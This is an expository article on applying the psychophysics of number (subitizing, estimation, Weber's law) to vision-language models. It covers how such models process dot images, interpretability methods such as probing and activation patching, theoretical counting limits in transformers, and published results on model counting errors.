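# Using the psychophysics of number to test how vision-language models represent quantity

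## How people and animals judge number, and how a vision-language model produces one

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements change as the thing they are judging changes. For example, an experimenter might measure how much heavier a second weight must be before someone notices the difference. In the psychophysics of number, an experimenter asks how many dots are in a set, or which of two sets has more, and records how accuracy, the size of errors and response time change as the sets grow. Psychologists have run such experiments on adults, infants and other animals, and some patterns are much the same in all of them.

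A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. Given a picture of dots and the question "how many?", it writes a number. Researchers have begun to test VLMs with the kind of display that psychologists designed for people, hoping that the pattern of answers will reveal something about what the model computes between the image and the number word. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how people arrive at a number and how a VLM produces one.

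### Three ways of judging number

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a three-year-old responds when asked how many crackers are on the table. If there are two or three, the child answers immediately and correctly. If there are about twelve, the child either guesses or counts, touching each cracker in turn, saying the number words, sliding the counted ones aside and announcing the last word as the total.

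Giving an immediate, exact answer is called subitizing, and adults do it too. Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) report in *Core systems of number* that adults name the number of dots quickly and almost perfectly when there are one to four, but that beyond four, errors or response times rise sharply and keep rising. Psychologists disagree about why the change comes after four. People may have a separate mechanism for tracking a few individual objects, or they may estimate small sets the same way they estimate large ones, but with too little noise to cause mistakes.

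The guess about the twelve crackers is estimation. Psychologists attribute it to an approximate number system, which represents numerosity (the number of items in a set, as perceived rather than named) as a rough magnitude. The system needs no number words, so it should be present in infants who have none. Infants cannot report what they see, but they look longer at things that are new to them, and Xu and Spelke (2000) used this in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*. They showed sixteen six-month-olds a series of displays, each with 8 dots for some infants and 16 for the others, until the infants' looking time had dropped by half or they had seen fourteen displays. Then they alternated displays of 8 and 16 dots. The infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7, and twelve of the sixteen looked longer at the new number. A second group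 of sixteen saw 8 and 12 dots and looked about equally long at both.

Sixteen dots normally take more ink than eight, so an infant could pass this test without any sense of number. Xu and Spelke made the dots smaller in the larger sets during the first phase, which evened out total area, brightness and length of contour. In the test phase, they kept dot size and density the same across all displays. *Relationships between magnitude representation, counting and memory in 4- to 7-year-old children* suggests that the infants may have reacted to a change in dot size instead of number. But the test dots all had the same diameter, so a reaction to size alone should not have favoured the new number.

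A barely significant result from sixteen infants is weak evidence on its own, but the wider pattern is more persuasive. Feigenson and colleagues report that six-month-olds also tell 16 dots from 32 but not 16 from 24. Infants can tell 8 from 16, which differ by the same eight dots as 16 and 24, so their success depends on the ratio between the sets. Psychologists call this Weber's law. People can distinguish finer ratios as they get older. At ten months, infants can tell 8 from 12 but not 8 from 10 (Xu and Arriaga, *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, 2007). Adults can distinguish sets in a ratio of 7 to 8 according to Feigenson and colleagues, or 9 to 10 according to *No intrinsic gender differences in children's earliest numerical abilities*.

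Other animals also estimate number. When rats have learned to press a lever a certain number of times, their totals scatter around that target. Feigenson and colleagues note that the standard deviation of these totals increases linearly with the target.

With very small sets, infants fail in a different way. In one experiment that Feigenson and colleagues describe, infants of ten to twelve months watched an experimenter hide crackers in two buckets and then chose a bucket. They picked the larger amount with 1 against 2 and with 2 against 3, but chose at random with 1 against 4, although four to one is a far easier ratio than three to two. Rhesus monkeys choosing between hidden apple slices succeeded at 3 against 4 but failed at 3 against 8. Ratio cannot explain these failures. The infants and monkeys seem to have been trying to remember each item separately and had more items than they could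 hold in memory.

Counting is a procedure that children have to learn, in which each item gets one number word and the last word gives the total. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, calls it an enactive task, meaning that people do it through actions such as pointing and saying or half-saying the words. Counting takes longer with every item, but it works beyond about four items and isn't inherently approximate. Its characteristic errors are skipping an item and counting one twice.

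### Signatures, and what a score leaves out

A signature is a regular, measurable pattern in judgements of number, such as the ratio limit in estimation or the sudden failure of infants with more than three crackers. Feigenson and colleagues argue that infants, adults and animals use the same two systems, since all of them show the same limits.

The argument for looking at patterns of this kind, and not only at success, comes from the study of animal minds. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, start from what they call a many-to-one mapping problem, in which several different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. An observer who sees a crow solve a puzzle cannot tell from the success alone how the crow did it. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* makes this point about causal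 reasoning. Because a powerful enough form of associative learning can account for success on the standard tests, the paper recommends that researchers study errors, biases and limits instead. Taylor and colleagues recommend much the same for comparisons between people, animals and machines.

Two people can get the same overall score for different reasons. Suppose each judges displays of one to ten dots, with every number shown equally often, and each gets 60% right. The first is always correct up to six dots and always wrong after that, by wider margins as dots are added. The second is right six times in ten at every number and off by exactly one the rest of the time. The first person has reached a capacity limit, while the second probably sees the number correctly but makes mistakes typing it. The score also depends on which displays the experimenter chose. If the test stopped at six dots,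 the first person would get 100% and the second would still get 60%.

Response times can mislead in the same way. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) had a person and three computer models of visual search look for a tiny face, seven pixels by seven, in fields of black and white pixels that ranged from 400 locations to nearly 320,000. Average search time rose roughly in a straight line with field size for the person and all three models, so telling the models apart required the full distribution of times. Most of the person's searches were short, with a long tail of slow ones. One model came close to that shape, while another had a minimum time that rose as the field grew, unlike the person's. The human data came from a single participant, so they are weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison does show that mechanisms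 with the same average time can have different distributions.

### Seven dots through a vision-language model

VLMs differ in the details of how they get from an image to a number, so it is easiest to follow one example, Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with a published design. Suppose the model receives a 512 × 512 pixel image of seven black dots on white, each 40 pixels across, and the question "How many dots are there?"

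The model first cuts the picture into patches. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) gives the patch size as 16 pixels, so this picture makes 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in total. Each patch becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage most of the vectors describe blank white, and a few describe a bit of curved edge or solid black.

These vectors pass through the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. In Qwen3-VL-2B the encoder has 24 layers, and in each layer every patch's vector can take in information from the others. A vector that at first represented a bit of curved edge can therefore come to reflect the whole dot, or other dots nearby.

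A projection then turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network, called the merger, that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The 1,024 patches become 256 visual tokens, each representing a square 32 pixels wide. A 40-pixel dot falls across at least four of those squares, and two dots that lie close together may share one, so the tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the dots. If the model represents each dot as a separate thing, which psychologists call individuation, it has to build that representation from tokens that each cover only part of the dot.

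The visual tokens then go into the language backbone, the language model that writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. In the example, the backbone receives 256 visual tokens and the handful of tokens in the question. It has 28 layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the word "dots" or the end of the question can draw on the visual tokens. The feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, stress that both steps add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, rather than replacing it. Researchers can therefore ask what any single component contributed.

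At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the token "7" has the highest score, the model writes 7. The readout is the conversion of whatever information the model holds about quantity into a number word, and it can fail even when every earlier step is correct. The image passes through the same 24 and 28 layers whether it contains seven dots or seventy. The model can use more steps for the larger set only by writing out intermediate text.

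Other designs bring the image in differently. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-3.2-Vision uses dedicated cross-attention layers to give the language model access to the image. Qwen3-VL takes visual tokens at the input, but it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder at the first three layers of the language backbone. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes an older model that receives a 336-pixel view as 576 tokens at the input and a sharper version of the picture at later layers. Swapping the visual tokens at the input of either of these last two models therefore doesn't replace all the image information the model receives.

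### Reading and changing activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes for a given input. A researcher can read all of them and overwrite any of them, which isn't possible with the brain activity of a child in a number experiment. Three tools are most important for this work.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the count, from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many images, stores the vectors from one layer, trains the classifier to predict the number of dots from them and then tests it on new images, without altering the model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, attach probes at every stage from the first visual vectors to the last language layer. Each layer holds too many vectors to use them all, so they average the vectors over the image patches, which can preserve the number of dots but blurs their positions.

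Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe this as the standard procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. With dots, it would take three runs: one on a seven-dot image, one on a five-dot image, and a third on the five-dot image with one vector copied in from the first run. If the answer moves from five towards seven, that vector carried something the answer depends on. Researchers usually track the difference between the two answers' logits to detect a partial shift even when the model still writes "5". A null result is harder to interpret. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together.

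Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to shift its answer. A researcher might average the activations for images of eight dots, subtract the average for images of six, and add the difference to the activations while the model processes a new image. If the answers go up, the model's output is sensitive to that direction, and the researcher can vary the size of the added vector to see whether the answers change gradually.

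Probing answers a different question from the other two. It tests what information is present in a model, which *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) distinguishes from what information the model uses. More dots mean more black on the page, so any layer that encodes darkness contains a rough guide to their number, and a probe can detect it whether or not any later layer uses it. Zhang and colleagues warn that high probe accuracy alone does not imply that the model uses the information. Experiments on language models support this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues in 2021 removed the information that probes had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's performance was not a reliable guide to how much the information mattered. To show that a model uses a count, researchers have to change the count inside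 it and see whether the answer changes.

Psychologists studying infants have mostly had to rely on behaviour, which sometimes can't settle which account is right. Feigenson and colleagues describe two accounts of the approximate number system. In one, the internal scale is evenly spaced and the noise grows with the number; in the other, the scale is compressed and the noise stays constant. The two predict almost the same behaviour. In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can overcome the many-to-one problem in its stronger form. With a VLM, a researcher can at least check a guess drawn from behaviour against the model's activations. This raises the question of whether a pattern found in people and animals can decide between accounts of how a model gets from seven dots to the token "7".

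## Four ways a model could arrive at a number

A VLM could get from seven dots to the token "7" in at least four ways. It could detect each dot and add up the detections. It could represent a rough magnitude that grows with the number of dots. It could update a counter as it processes the dots one by one. Or it could answer from memory, either because the picture looks familiar or because some numbers are common answers. One model may well mix these, for example by adding up detections for small sets and guessing for large ones.

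### What each mechanism takes in and computes

A model that detects and sums first has to group its visual tokens into objects. Each object then adds one to the total, whatever its size. *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes an early system that works this way. It selects boxes around objects one at a time, and its answer is the number of boxes selected. The selected boxes can be inspected to see what the system counted. In one example, it gave the correct answer, three, but had selected objects that had nothing to do with the question.

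A VLM keeps no such list of boxes. *Counting Circuits* (2026) treats grouping tokens into objects as a separate stage and tests for it with a probe that predicts whether two visual tokens belong to the same object. The difficulty of grouping depends partly on where the objects fall. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, trained a small vision transformer, the kind of network most VLMs use as a vision encoder, on black disks 14 pixels across and patches 16 pixels wide. With every disk in the centre of a patch, a probe could tell all the counts apart after one pass through the training data. With disks placed at random it took nine passes, and with each disk straddling two patches it took fourteen. When the disks are centred, their number equals the number of patches that aren't blank, so a network can score perfectly without representing any disk as an object.

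Suppose a model detects each object with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It will be exactly right on 77% of displays with five objects and 36% of displays with twenty. The standard deviation of its totals will be about 0.5 for five objects and about 1 for twenty. The standard deviation only doubles when the number of objects quadruples, so the estimates become more precise relative to the number.

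A model could represent number as a graded magnitude, the kind psychologists attribute to the approximate number system. It could compute this magnitude from any summary of the image that grows with number, without picking out individual objects. The result is a noisy position on an internal scale, so errors should fall on both sides of the true number, mostly close to it. If the scale is logarithmic and the noise is constant, four times as many objects produce four times the scatter in the answers, as Weber's law requires. If the magnitude reflects the amount of black in the image, changing the size of the dots will change the answer.

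A running counter takes the items in some order and adds one for each. A model can write out the count as it goes, which requires text for every item. Keeping the count inside the network is harder. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) that one position cannot use a value that another position is still computing in the same layer, so each handoff from item to item takes a layer. The 28-layer backbone of Qwen3-VL-2B could therefore count at most 29 dots this way. This limit applies only to internal counters that go item by item, since a transformer can also combine evidence from many items in parallel. There is some evidence that both language models and VLMs have internal counters that update across items (Hasani, 2026).

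If every step of a count fails with the same probability γ, the chance of counting N items correctly is (1 − γ) to the power N. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to models that list items one by one. The same formula applies to independent missed detections.

 

We therefore cannot distinguish a counter from a parallel sum by accuracy alone, but we could by intervening on the model. Overwriting a counter's running total halfway through should shift every later count by the same amount, whereas a parallel sum has no running total to overwrite.

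Answering from memory can take two forms. A model may recognise an arrangement, such as the five dots on a die, and give the number that goes with it. Or it may have too little evidence to decide and give a number that was common in its training data. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, asked Gemini 1.5 to count repeated items in long sequences, and its most frequent answer by far was 100. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven language models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was right on every list of ten but on only 5% of lists of eleven. It tended to replace odd numbers with a nearby even one. Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2-32B repeatedly gave the same few mid-sized numbers.

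A smooth loss of precision would not drop a model's accuracy from 100% to 5% when one item is added. But a model that falls back on common answers may also have another mechanism for representing quantity, since a probe could usually still recover the true count when the answer was wrong. For pictures, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates recognition, numerosity and articulation as stages where a count can be lost, and the fallback would belong to articulation.

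| Mechanism | Errors | Effect of set size | Effect of area and density | Effect of changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and sum | Missed or doubled objects; scatter grows with the square root of the number if errors are independent | Exact accuracy declines steadily | Dot size matters little once objects are detectable; crowding can merge neighbours | Erasing any one object lowers the answer by one |
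| Graded magnitude | Near misses on both sides; scatter grows in proportion to the number on a logarithmic scale | Exact accuracy declines smoothly | Either can shift the answer | Adding a vector moves the answer gradually |
| Running counter | Skipped or repeated items | More text per item, or a sharp limit if the model runs out of internal steps | Dot size matters little; a confusing layout causes skips | Overwriting the state partway shifts all later counts equally |
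| Recognition or fallback | Exact on familiar patterns; otherwise the same few numbers, however far off | Irregular, depending on how common each number is | Rearranging the same dots can change the answer | No effect at first, then a jump to another common number |

These predictions apply to pure cases. A graded magnitude built from well-separated objects, for instance, would be as robust to changes in area as a sum is.

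### Why attention has trouble adding

Attention is badly suited to summing, even though summing sounds like the easiest of the four methods. An attention step gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) illustrates the problem with a picture of one cat and a second picture made of two copies of the first, side by side. Each cat in the second picture gets half the weight of the single cat, so the average is the same. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues make the same argument about text in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024). Repeating a whole passage doubles every count, but an attention layer with no information about position gives the same output.

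A model can still recover the count if the input contains something that does not increase with the number of objects. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a model that uses a marker at the start of the sequence in this way. The more matching tokens there are, the smaller the marker's share of attention, and a later step can work out the count from that share. In a picture, the blank background can serve a similar purpose.

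Suppose an image has 576 patches, of which n contain one object each and the rest are background, and attention gives every object patch 100 times the weight of a background patch. The objects' combined weight is 100n and the background's is 576 − n, so the objects' share of the total is 100n/(99n + 576). Going from 4 objects to 5 raises the share from 0.412 to 0.467, a step of 0.055. Going from 40 to 41 raises it by 0.0027, about a twentieth as much. On a logarithmic scale, the second step would be about a ninth of the first.

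Che and colleagues derive the general formula for a single attention head with identical objects on a uniform background. In this setting, the distance between the internal states for neighbouring counts is proportional to the step in the share. A readout must therefore be 20 times as sensitive to tell 40 from 41 as to tell 4 from 5, even when the model has individuated every object perfectly.

Plain mean pooling gives every patch the same weight, so the objects' share is n/576 and each additional object adds 0.0017, however many there already are. Beyond about 52 objects, these steps are larger than the steps under selective attention. But mean pooling tracks how many patches the objects cover, so one object spread over four patches counts as much as four objects that cover one patch each. The result is linear in number only if all the objects are the same size.

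If the noise in the internal state is the same at every count, the scatter in the answers equals that noise divided by the size of the step. The scatter stays constant under mean pooling, grows in proportion to n on a logarithmic scale, and grows roughly with the square of n under selective attention once n is well above six. For independent missed detections, it grows with the square root of n. Nearly all of these mechanisms predict that a model gets worse as the count rises, so the decline alone doesn't identify the mechanism, but its rate can help.

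Two points on the curve are not enough to distinguish attention from a logarithmic scale, however. If attention favoured object patches by a factor of 44 instead of 100, its steps would also shrink ninefold between 4 and 40, just as on a logarithmic scale. The two would still differ for very small sets. The step from one object to two is 3.1 times the step from four to five on the logarithmic scale, but only 1.4 times with this weaker attention. The noise may also vary with number, in which case the same internal scale can produce a different error curve.

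Even so, a rate can rule out simple accounts, such as a constant chance of error per record. Shan and colleagues asked language models to count records scattered through a passage of 1,000 tokens and to answer immediately. Median accuracy across twelve groups of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. If the chance of error per record were constant, 30% accuracy at ten records would imply 70% at three and 9% at twenty. The models did better than that at three and worse at twenty.

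### Theoretical limits on counting in transformers

Yehudai and colleagues studied how large a transformer has to be to count how often a given token occurs in a text, and they describe two methods. One uses a single attention layer to produce a histogram of the tokens in the text. This works if the model's vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token, because each kind can then have its own dimension. With more kinds of token than dimensions, the vectors overlap and the histogram contains errors.

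The other method works with fewer dimensions. The model attends only to the tokens that match the one in question, so each of c matches gets a weight of 1/c. A feed-forward step then turns 1/c back into c. The weights get closer together as the count rises, from 0.25 and 0.20 for 4 and 5 matches to 0.0250 and 0.0244 for 40 and 41. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward step precise enough to separate such close values must become wider in proportion to the length of the text.

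The limit on dimensions hardly matters for black dots on a white page, because the model only has to distinguish dots from background. Undoing a division is still difficult, but the difficulty is one of precision and size, since suitable transformers do exist. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express conditions on counts defined by polynomials of any degree, which are far more complicated than a total.

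How much precision a model needs depends on its readout. Shaffy and colleagues compared two readouts for a single attention layer. One produces a number on a continuous scale and rounds it. Ordinary softmax attention spaces the counts unevenly, so this readout has to work where the steps are nearly equal and stretch them, which requires larger weights as the maximum count rises. The other has a separate output for each number and picks the one with the highest score. It needs only the order of the counts, and its weights can stay the same size however high it counts.

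A VLM's choice among number tokens resembles the second kind, so crowded internal states do not by themselves force a wrong answer, but they do make the answer fragile. In the classifiers that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest gap between the winning score and the runner-up fell from about a thousandth for a maximum count of 100 to about a millionth for 1,000. Limited numerical precision can erase such small gaps. Barbero and colleagues prove that, if positional information fades with distance, a model's final states for n and n + 1 copies of a repeated token become arbitrarily close as n grows. Once n is large enough, a model that stores its numbers with finite precision must therefore respond to both in the same way.

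Trained language models show crowding too. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that the average states for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. In Qwen3-4B, Shaffy and colleagues found that the gap for counts of 91 to 100 was 45% of the gap for counts of 1 to 10. A purely logarithmic scale would have reduced it to about 4%. Their simple attention model doesn't explain the result either. With equal attention to targets and distractors, the model predicts equal spacing for prompts of the same length, as all of theirs were. The high-count states also curved through more dimensions, so the distance between them doesn't directly measure position on one scale.

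Che and colleagues report that the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate on counts whose internal states were better separated, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation is based on only the counts from one to ten, and having more objects to count could reduce both separation and accuracy without one causing the other.

### Do language models count with a finite stock of states?

A model might also have a limited number of internal states that stand for counts and fail when it runs out of them. Dai and Fan proposed this in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) and compared it to counting on fingers. They gave language models strings of identical items, such as repeated "a"s separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Models were exact up to some length and then jumped to round numbers like 500 or 1,000, sometimes far from the true count. If the models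 had been making a continuous estimate, their errors should have grown smoothly.

A revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), covers 205 models. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the exact answer is more common than a wrong one. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths a tenth the size of the capacity.

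That drop is much too abrupt for the smooth mechanisms. If noise is normally distributed and follows Weber's law, the number must increase fivefold for exact accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. If each item has a constant chance of error, the number must increase sevenfold. Even with selective attention, where errors grow with the square of the number, it must more than double. A hard limit fits better, and so does a switch to guessing once the evidence becomes too weak.

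The finger analogy fits the later results less well. People can count anything on their fingers, but one leading model could count letters to 89 when they were separated by commas and only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Some wrong answers also seemed to keep part of the count. Of 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. However, that model reasons in text before answering, and these errors may have occurred during that reasoning.

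Dai and Fan also examined the internal activations of six open-weight models. In five of them, a linear readout from an early layer kept rising past the model's capacity, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its earlier slope. That layer therefore still held some information about the extra items, which is hard to reconcile with the model having run out of distinct states. At the last layer, the readout fell as the true count rose. The models seem to fail at least partly in carrying the count forward to the answer.

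Another of their experiments supports a running state. They replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the string continue. If the model carries a count from item to item, it should continue from the other sequence's total. It continued from exactly that total in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. A string of text presents its items in a fixed order, with a separator after each one, but a vision encoder processes all the dots in a picture together. A VLM may therefore have no comparable sequence to count along.

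## Weber's law and the growth of error with number

If a VLM represents number as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, its errors should grow in proportion to the number of objects. People's errors grow roughly this way when they have no time to count. Psychologists measure this growth by briefly showing people sets of dots. In a comparison task, people judge which of two sets has more dots. In an estimation task, they judge how many dots are in one set, with many trials for each number.

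### The Weber fraction

The standard model of comparison assumes that each set produces a noisy internal value. If the same number of dots, n, appears many times, the values follow a normal distribution centred on n, with a standard deviation of w × n. The constant w is the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means sharper perception. The observer picks the set with the larger value. The difference between the two values has a mean of |n₁ − n₂| and a standard deviation of w√(n₁² + n₂²), so the chance of a correct answer is

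accuracy = Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)* gives the same formula in another notation.

Suppose w is 0.15, a standard assumption for adults. When an observer compares 10 dots with 12, the difference of 2 divided by the noise of 2.34 is 0.85, so the observer is right 80% of the time. For 20 dots and 24, the difference and the noise both double, so accuracy is still 80%. For 20 and 22, the difference is 2 again, but the noise is 4.46, so accuracy drops to 67%.

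In an estimation task, the corresponding measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. Under Weber's law, this ratio is the same at every number. Researchers often plot the logarithm of the standard deviation against the logarithm of the mean. The slope is 1 if errors grow in proportion to the number and 0.5 if they grow with its square root.

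### How closely people and animals follow the law

Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, showed adults an odd numeral from 7 to 25 and asked them to press a key that many times, pressing too fast to count. Both the average number of presses and its variability grew in proportion to the target. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, repeated the task with eight adults and targets from 2 to 32. Participants said "the" at every press, which kept them from counting under their breath. Weber's law predicts that the coefficient of variation will have a slope of 0 against the target on logarithmic axes, and the average slope was −0.06.

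Most of the same people also did the task while counting aloud. The slope was then −0.51, or −0.69 when they counted in tens. If each step has an independent chance of error, the slope should be −0.5. The pattern of error therefore depended on whether people counted, even though the tasks were nearly the same. The samples were small, but results like this make signatures look useful for identifying mechanisms.

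The size of the noise varies. Halberda, Sires and Feigenson (2006), in *Multiple spatially overlapped sets can be enumerated in parallel*, put the coefficient of variation in earlier studies of adults between about 0.14 and 0.4. The noise also depends on the experiment. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* relates the spread of people's estimates to the range of numbers they could expect.

*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares people, macaques and crows on one task. Each subject saw a set of dots, waited, and then had to respond only if a second display had the same number. For sets of 4 to 30 dots, the Weber fraction was 0.55 for both the twenty people and the two macaques, and 1.42 for the two crows. The crows may discriminate number better than this result suggests, because their displays did not require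 fine discrimination.

These values are not comparable with the w of the formula, because Nieder's Weber fraction is the relative difference that a subject detects half the time. A value of 0.55 means that when the target was 20 dots, people noticed a change to 31 on half the trials. In the comparison task, an observer with a w of 0.15 would tell 20 from 31 about 98% of the time. A model's Weber fraction can be compared with a human one only if both come from the same task and use the same definition.

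The evidence for Weber's law is also weaker than often assumed. For decades, the textbook animal example was Platt and Johnson's 1971 experiment, in which two rats had to press a lever 4, 8, 16 or 24 times. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, remeasured the published curves and fitted how the scatter grew with number. The exponents were 0.48 and 0.55, close to a square root and far from the 1 that Weber's law requires. Rats have no number words, so a square-root pattern cannot be specific to verbal counting. Any sum of independent, equally noisy steps would produce the same pattern.

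The same reanalysis covers people who estimated displays of 10 to 80 dots. Their coefficient of variation rose from 0.18 at 10 dots to 0.28 at 30, then fell to 0.11 at 80. They could only answer in multiples of ten from 10 to 80, which reduces errors at both ends. Even after the reanalysis allowed for this, a constant coefficient did not fit. The best fits assumed that people switch to judging density when there are many dots. In another experiment, with 10 to 400 dots, two people had exponents of 0.75 and 0.71. A meta-analysis, *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, finds that Weber's law holds approximately on average, with large departures in both directions. A model whose errors grow with an exponent of 0.7 is therefore within the human range.

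### Two codes with the same curve

The formula above assumes a linear code, in which the scale is evenly spaced and the noise is proportional to the number. For a logarithmic code with constant noise σ, accuracy in the comparison task is Φ(|ln n₁ − ln n₂| / (σ√2)). With σ at 0.15, this gives 80.5% for 10 against 12, compared with 80.3% for the linear code. The two predictions differ by at most half a percentage point at any ratio. Where they differ most, an experimenter would need roughly 9,000 trials to detect the difference, and a slightly larger σ would remove much of it.

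Psychologists have looked for other ways to distinguish the linear and logarithmic codes. Nieder's subjects found it easier to reject numbers below the target than numbers equally far above it, and this asymmetry vanished when the numbers were plotted on a logarithmic axis. Nieder takes this as support for a logarithmic scale, but the linear code predicts the same asymmetry if the representations of both numbers are noisy. Difficulty then depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so with a target of 10, a display of 8 is exactly as hard to reject as one of 12.5.

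Cordes and colleagues favour the linear code because people and animals seem able to subtract one quantity from another. Subtracting the logarithm of 4 from that of 8 gives the logarithm of 2, and so does subtracting the logarithm of 10 from that of 20, so the actual differences, 4 and 10, are lost. This argument assumes that the brain subtracts the stored values directly, but it could convert them back to a linear scale first. Dehaene's *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* argues that recordings from number neurons in monkeys settled the question in favour of the logarithmic code.

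### How vision-language models' errors grow

Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, gave seven VLMs pictures of 1 to 10 objects and asked how many there were. The objects were apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots or regularly spaced clip art, with 50 pictures for each combination of kind and number. They tried three wordings of the question on each model and kept the best. They also gave five image generators the reverse task, asking for 100 pictures of each number of apples, people, butterflies or dots. They counted the objects in the generated pictures with an object detector tuned on 4,000 hand-labelled pictures.

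One of several scores for the models is the counting level, which is borrowed from research on children. A "three-knower", for example, answers "three" at least 67% of the time when there are three objects, and less than half the time when there are not. Another score compares a model's full table of answers at each number with that of an ideal human observer, who is always right up to four and follows Weber's law with a w of 0.15 above that.

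| Model | Task | Correct | Average error as a share of the number | Counting level | Correlation with ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Naming | 89% | 1% | 4 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Naming | 82% | 2% | 4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V | Naming | 74% | 13% | 4 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Pro | Naming | 60% | 10% | 4 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA 34B | Naming | 37% | 13% | 2 | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2 | Naming | 29% | 33% | 1 | 0.52 |
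| ViLT | Naming | 28% | 27% | 1 | 0.67 |
| FLUX | Producing | 44% | 25% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Producing | 41% | 26% | 3 | 0.91 |
| DALL-E 2 | Producing | 34% | 37% | 2 | 0.83 |
| DALL-E 3 | Producing | 32% | 47% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Producing | 28% | 39% | 1 | 0.77 |

Testolin and colleagues conclude that the best models broadly follow the human pattern of estimation. The correlations are high, but they are a poor test of Weber's law because they depend mostly on the four numbers that the ideal observer always gets right. A model that never made a mistake would still score about 0.8. A model that was exact up to four and had the same spread of errors at every number from five to ten would violate Weber's law but score about 0.99.

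The size of the errors is more informative. The ideal observer is right about 62% of the time, and its wrong answers are off by about 18% of the true number. GPT-4V was right more often, but its wrong answers were off by about half the true number on average. Such rare, very large errors do not look like smooth noise around the right answer. Gemini's wrong answers were off by about a quarter of the true number, and the larger Qwen model's by roughly a tenth.

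*Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tests the law more directly by fitting the slope of the spread of answers against their mean on logarithmic axes. GPT-4V's slopes were 0.98 for people, 1.07 for butterflies and 1.23 for clip art, none significantly different from the 1 that Weber's law predicts, but its slope for dots was only 0.73. Gemini's results fitted a straight line only for pictures of people, with a slope of 0.62. DALL-E 3 came closest to Weber's law, with slopes from 0.85 to 1.10 across all four kinds of object.

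Each of these slopes is based on at most ten numbers, and on fewer for models that made no errors on small sets, so a slope can be far from 1 without differing from it significantly. A slope near 1 is also weak evidence of a human-like number sense. ViLT had slopes of 1.11 for people and 1.14 for butterflies, although it was right only 28% of the time and often gave stock answers. The range is also short, since the ideal observer's noise only doubles from five to ten objects.

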